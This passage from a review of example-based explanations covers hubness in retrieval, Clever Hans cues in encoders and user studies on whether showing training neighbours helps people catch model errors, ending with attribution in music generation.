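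Detecting hubs requires only a set of queries and their neighbours. *NeighborRetr* (2025) counts how many of the queries have entry $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours, a number written $N_k(x)$. With 10,000 queries, 10,000 entries and ten neighbours per query, the average count is 10, so an entry with a count of 2,000 is clearly a hub. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) summarises the whole memory by the skewness of the counts,

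$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x\left(\frac{N_k(x)-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3,$$

where $n$ is the number of entries and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. Skewness is zero if the counts are symmetric around their mean and large if a few entries dominate. *GICDM* (2026) describes another measure, the fraction of "antihubs", which are never among any other point's nearest neighbours. In a model that reads only $k$ entries, an antihub may take up space in the memory without ever having a share.

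A user can compare an entry's read weight for one query with its average over many other queries. If e1 has a read weight of 0.40 for this query and 0.38 on average, very little of its weight is specific to this query. A typical example of a common class should be near many queries, so being a hub (an entry that is near many queries) isn't always a fault. But a mislabeled hub can damage many predictions, so it makes sense to check the labels of hubs first.

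*Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) rescales the similarities to make the counts less skewed. Rescaling changes the read weights, so it produces a somewhat different predictor rather than correcting the explanation of the original one.

### Encoders that match on the wrong cue

An encoder can also group inputs by a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in its data. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioners' facial expressions.

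In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used BiLRP to look for such cues in encoders trained without class labels. One was PubMedCLIP, which learned from medical images and their captions. A classifier built on it detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. The X-rays came from two collections, and all the COVID-19 cases were in the smaller one. Within that collection, accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19. For two pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, BiLRP traced the similarity to text printed on the images. A doctor who saw only the nearest neighbours would have seen other COVID-19 cases and might well have trusted the match.

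Two pairs are too few to show how often the encoder uses text, but an experiment with photographs of trucks gives some idea. BiLRP showed that CLIP, a general encoder for images and captions, matched two garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues put the logo on every test photograph, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. They then removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, and accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%. The logo therefore affected some predictions, but most didn't depend on it. Two other encoders matched the trucks themselves, so the cue that neighbours share can depend on the encoder.

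These classifiers had no memory of training examples. Kauffmann and colleagues found a similar problem in D2Neighbors, which detects manufacturing defects by measuring how far a product photograph is from stored photographs of good products. Its score can be split exactly by stored example and then by pixel:

$$R_i=\sum_j w_j\,o(x)\,\frac{(x_i-u_{ji})^2}{\|x-u_j\|^2},$$

where $o(x)$ is the defect score, $w_j$ is the read weight of stored photograph $u_j$, and $i$ is a pixel value. Much of the score came from the defects, but some came from fine-grained noise in the background. Changing to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out that noise, raised the fraction of missed defects from 4% to 26%. Blurring all the images before comparing them almost removed the loss. PatchCore, which keeps a memory of encoded image patches, was affected too. Its F1 score fell from 0.92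 to 0.85 after the change, and with blurring it was 0.96.

Comparing accuracy across subgroups can reveal a spurious cue, but only if someone has recorded which group each example belongs to. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that BiLRP needs no such records. With a memory-based predictor, one can also edit the suspected cue in the query and run the retrieval again. If replacing the grass behind a cow with sand retrieves camels, the match depended on the background. Editing can itself make an image unusual for the encoder, so the test should include a comparison edit of similar size that leaves the cue unchanged.

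## Do people judge a model better when shown the examples behind its output?

A doctor who sees that a model has matched a chest X-ray to earlier COVID-19 cases may accept its diagnosis, even if the match came from text printed on the images. But the earlier cases could also help the doctor notice that this patient is different. To find out which happens, researchers compare people's answers when they see a model's outputs with and without examples. They measure several outcomes, which don't always change together.

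| Outcome | Typical measurement |
|---|---|
| Predicting the model | People guess what the model will do with a new input |
| Catching errors | People accept or reject outputs, some of which are wrong |
| Deciding with help | People see the model's answer and then give their own |
| Trust | People rate statements such as "I trust the algorithm" |
| Satisfaction | People rate how helpful or pleasing the explanation is |

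*Evaluating XAI* (Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers, 2021) compared examples with explicit rules as explanations of a system's advice. The rules helped people identify the factor that had decided the advice, but neither rules nor examples helped them predict the system's behaviour.

Trust and satisfaction are poor measures of understanding. Someone who understands a poor model should trust it less, so higher trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. People may also like an explanation because it is familiar or easy to look at. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes trust, the willingness to rely on a system, from reliance, the act of doing so. Explanations don't consistently raise trust. The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* covers seven medical imaging studies. Four linked explanations to higher trust, two found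 little or no effect, and one was inconclusive.

A user's overall accuracy in judging answers can also hide over-reliance, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect output from an AI system or handing it a decision that it shouldn't make. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without examples, a user accepts 70 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 80 correct judgements. With examples, the user accepts 78 right answers but rejects only 2 wrong ones. The total is still 80, but the user now accepts 18 wrong answers instead of 10.

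### Examples in a drawing game

In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) tested two kinds of example on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a network tries to name the object a person draws. Normative examples are other people's drawings of the same object, and comparative examples are drawings that resemble the user's but show other objects.

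When the network failed to recognise a drawing, users who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples didn't always improve users' opinions. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations.

The normative examples do better on these ratings. But if the network fails to recognise a drawing of an avocado, other people's drawings of avocados show only what it would have recognised. Drawings of pears may reveal more about why it failed, even if they make it look less capable. The ratings also don't measure whether people could predict the network's next mistake, only how well they felt they understood it.

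### Nearest neighbours against heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, directly measured how well people catch a network's errors. They asked 320 lay users to accept or reject the label a network had given a photograph. Every user saw the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap of the photograph, and others saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. Half of the users judged everyday images from ImageNet, and the rest judged dog breeds.

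| Explanation | Correct judgements, everyday images | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Compared with no explanation, showing users neighbours raised their accuracy on everyday images by about 0.5 standard deviations and lowered it on dogs by about 0.4 standard deviations. The gain is notable because every user had already seen three random training images of the predicted class before each question. In a follow-up on everyday images, 11 machine-learning researchers were also more accurate with neighbours than with Grad-CAM (76.7% against 68.0%).

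The loss on dogs came from photographs that the researchers had altered slightly to make the network fail. On these, the neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and users tended to agree with the wrong label. On unaltered dog photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs, users with neighbours were right 82.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% for automatically accepting every label with a confidence of at least 0.5. Neighbours therefore helped with ordinary errors but did harm when the error was hard for a lay person to see.

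About two thirds of the labels in the test were wrong, so a user who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. All the dog groups did worse than that, which suggests that people were too ready to accept labels they couldn't check.

An explanation's usefulness in such studies doesn't show that it is faithful to the model. One heatmap in the table came from a separate program that highlights the main object in a photograph and has no access to the classifier, yet its users did about as well as those with Grad-CAM. The neighbours helped with everyday images even though this network had no memory and didn't use them to reach its answer. They probably helped by showing users what the predicted class looks like.

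### When a neighbour makes an error look right

The main risk is that a convincing training example will make a wrong output look justified. Kenny, Ford and colleagues studied this in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (2021), using handwritten digits, which nearly everyone can read. Ford, Kenny and Keane describe two of the experiments in *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020). Participants rated the correctness of each of a network's classifications from 1 to 5. One group saw the three nearest training images found by a twin system, while the other saw three unrelated labelled digits, so both screens looked alike.

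In the experiment with 165 participants, the average rating of wrong classifications was 1.82 with neighbours and 1.62 without. In the other, with 184 participants, it was 1.40 with neighbours and 1.24 without. These differences are about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, and the neighbours accounted for roughly 3% and 5% of the variation in ratings. The neighbours had no reliable effect on ratings of right classifications, or on trust or satisfaction. Trust did depend on the network's error rate, and in the first experiment it was much lower at 30% than at 3%.

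People who saw the neighbours still clearly disagreed with the wrong classifications. Part of the shift may be reasonable, because if the network has called a 6 a 0, seeing training images of 0s that look like 6s makes the mistake easier to understand. But participants were rating whether the answer was correct, which doesn't depend on how understandable the mistake is.

The danger is probably greater when users can't interpret the input themselves. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment by Taesiri and colleagues in which users accepted 81.5% of wrong labels for bird species after seeing examples from the predicted class. The examples often failed to alert users to the errors, though this figure alone doesn't show how many of the wrong labels they would have accepted without examples.

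In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) tried to choose better examples for such users. They showed 98 English speakers 36 digits in Kannada, an Indian script that the participants were not expected to know. Half of the network's labels were wrong. One group saw the nearest neighbours from the predicted class, and the other saw more typical members of it. To choose these, the method gives each training image $n$ the score

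$$L(n)=\sum_i \big\|M_i\odot(n-P_c)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $P_c$ is the median image of the predicted class and each mask $M_i$ picks out a region that matters for that class. The images with the lowest scores become the examples.

Typical examples helped people catch errors more than nearest neighbours did. People shown typical examples gave wrong labels a lower average rating than people shown nearest neighbours (2.49 against 2.83), while ratings of right labels were almost the same (4.33 against 4.35). They also judged more labels correctly (70% against 65%, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations) and spent less time on each image (12.9 seconds against 15.7). The two groups gave similar ratings for helpfulness, trust and satisfaction, so those ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

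But the typical examples explain less about the individual prediction. The query doesn't appear in the formula, so it can affect which examples are chosen only through its predicted class and any shortlist of candidates. The chosen images were also farther from the query than its nearest neighbours (6.87 against 4.92 on average). In a memory-based predictor, the chosen examples could be entries with little or no read weight. An interface could show both kinds, but it would have to label which are typical of the class and which were used in the prediction.

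### Sonographers and a model that uses its examples

Most of these experiments used ordinary networks and found the examples afterwards. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) used a version of ProtoPNet, which produces its output by comparing a new image with stored parts of training images. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They worked first without the model, then with its estimates, and finally with both its estimates and the matching parts of training images.

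The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone and 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimates, a large improvement (1.47 standard deviations). It was 14.3 days when they also saw the examples. This further change was small (0.26 standard deviations) and could easily have been due to chance. It could also have come from practice, because they always saw the examples last. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its estimates.

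Individual results varied widely around the average. Six of the ten clinicians had smaller errors with the examples, by up to 7.1 days, and four had larger ones, by up to 4.6 days. Those who found the examples more helpful tended to improve more, with a correlation of −0.74 between helpfulness ratings and the change in error. Ratings can therefore give some indication of benefit, although the sample was small and the clinicians gave their ratings afterwards. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

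Confidence rose slightly with the examples, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5, while agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.30 to 3.00, which was not a significant change. To measure reliance, Nicolson and colleagues calculated how far each clinician moved towards the model:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{p_1-p_2}{p_1-m},$$

where $p_1$ is the clinician's estimate alone, $p_2$ is the estimate after seeing the model's output, and $m$ is the model's estimate. For example, a clinician who first says 200 days, sees a model estimate of 180 and changes to 187 has a weight of advice of 0.65. That was the average without examples. With them it was 0.71, again not a significant change.

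They counted it as over-reliance if the clinician moved towards a model estimate that was worse than the clinician's own, and as under-reliance if the clinician failed to move towards a better one. If the true age in the example were 195 days, moving from 200 to 187 would be over-reliance. Moving only to 198 would be too, even though that reduces the error from 5 days to 3. By this measure, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance when clinicians had the examples.

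Some clinicians found the examples confusing, and one couldn't see why some came from completely different stages of pregnancy. The researchers had deliberately let each stored part count towards several gestational ages, because the same feature can be useful at more than one. An example can therefore be a real part of the computation and still make no sense to an expert, especially one who normally estimates age by measuring the fetus's head.

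Studies of other kinds of explanation show that the results depend on the design. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with detailed explanations in dermatological terms than with a plain AI system. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), radiographers saw heatmaps and AI diagnoses with a confidence score, which generally improved their accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong.

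### Showing opposing examples

In several of these experiments, every neighbour came from the predicted class, so the examples matched the label whether it was right or wrong and gave users no evidence that it was right. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues instead showed one image from each of the network's five most probable classes. In their study of 60 users judging bird labels, accuracy was 64.58% with these images and 54.55% with five images from the top class. They attribute the gain to less over-reliance on the network.

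The same kind of comparison can also improve the model. A second network scores how likely the query and each class's nearest image are to show the same species, and the system multiplies that score by the classifier's original confidence in that class. The nearest images therefore affect the output, whereas in the user study they only illustrated it. If two species have confidences of 0.5 and 0.4 but comparison scores of 0.3 and 0.9, the products are 0.15 and 0.36, so the system picks the second species. This method raised the accuracy of the paper's best bird classifier from 85.83% to 88.59%.

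A memory-based vote already includes the examples that count against the prediction. In the five-entry memory, a display of e1 and e2 would show only label A, while adding e3 would show a vote of 0.20 for B. Memory Wrap can likewise show images with positive weight that belong to another class. The display should include the weights. Without them, an opposing example with a read weight of 0.001 would look as important as one with 0.20, and users might start rejecting good predictions.

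### Showing how much support there is

A high read weight doesn't guarantee a close match. If all five raw weights in the example were a hundred times smaller, e1 would still have a read weight of 0.40. So a display could also compare the total raw weight with the totals for ordinary queries, much as Card and colleagues' credibility score does.

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues) describes an interface for electrocardiograms that shows an input's nearest neighbours both individually and in aggregate. Users can also edit the input and see how the output changes, so they don't have to judge the model by resemblance alone.

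Users also need to know how much a short list leaves out. In the ultrasound study, four stored parts accounted for an average of 42% of the model's reasoning before the researchers removed its weaker connections, and 80% afterwards. Without the percentage, four pictures would look equally complete in both cases.

### Saying what the score measures

The label "Similar case, 40%" is ambiguous. An interface could show that e1 supplied 40% of the vote and that without it the probability of A would fall from 72.5% to 54.2%. For a network without a memory, it should show that the examples resemble the query but that nobody has measured their influence. Common pitfalls listed in Microsoft's design guidance include using similarity criteria that mean nothing to users and showing too few or too many examples.

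The wording matters a great deal in music, where people may read a list of songs as a list of works the output borrowed from. Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024), in *Exploring Musical Roots*, use audio embeddings to find similar training songs and call this "influence attribution". AI-tribution, a 2026 study from the same laboratory, showed 26 users of a music generator the training songs most similar to its output. Because the researchers staged part of the system's behaviour and didn't measure which songs had influenced the music, the study can show how people respond to such a list, but not whether the list is accurate.

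*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) distinguishes between estimates of influence, searches for similar works, and records of the music a system used as input. It reports that similarity rankings from audio embeddings largely agree with human listeners' judgments. This agreement is good evidence that the songs sound alike, but it doesn't show whether any of them changed the model's weights, because listeners can't hear that.

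Influence scores would produce a very different list. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that earlier studies found the same few training items ranked as the most influential for almost every output. If a company used these scores to pay musicians, the same few musicians would receive part of almost every payment. A listener who saw their songs listed beside almost every new track would probably think the system was broken, even if the estimates were correct.
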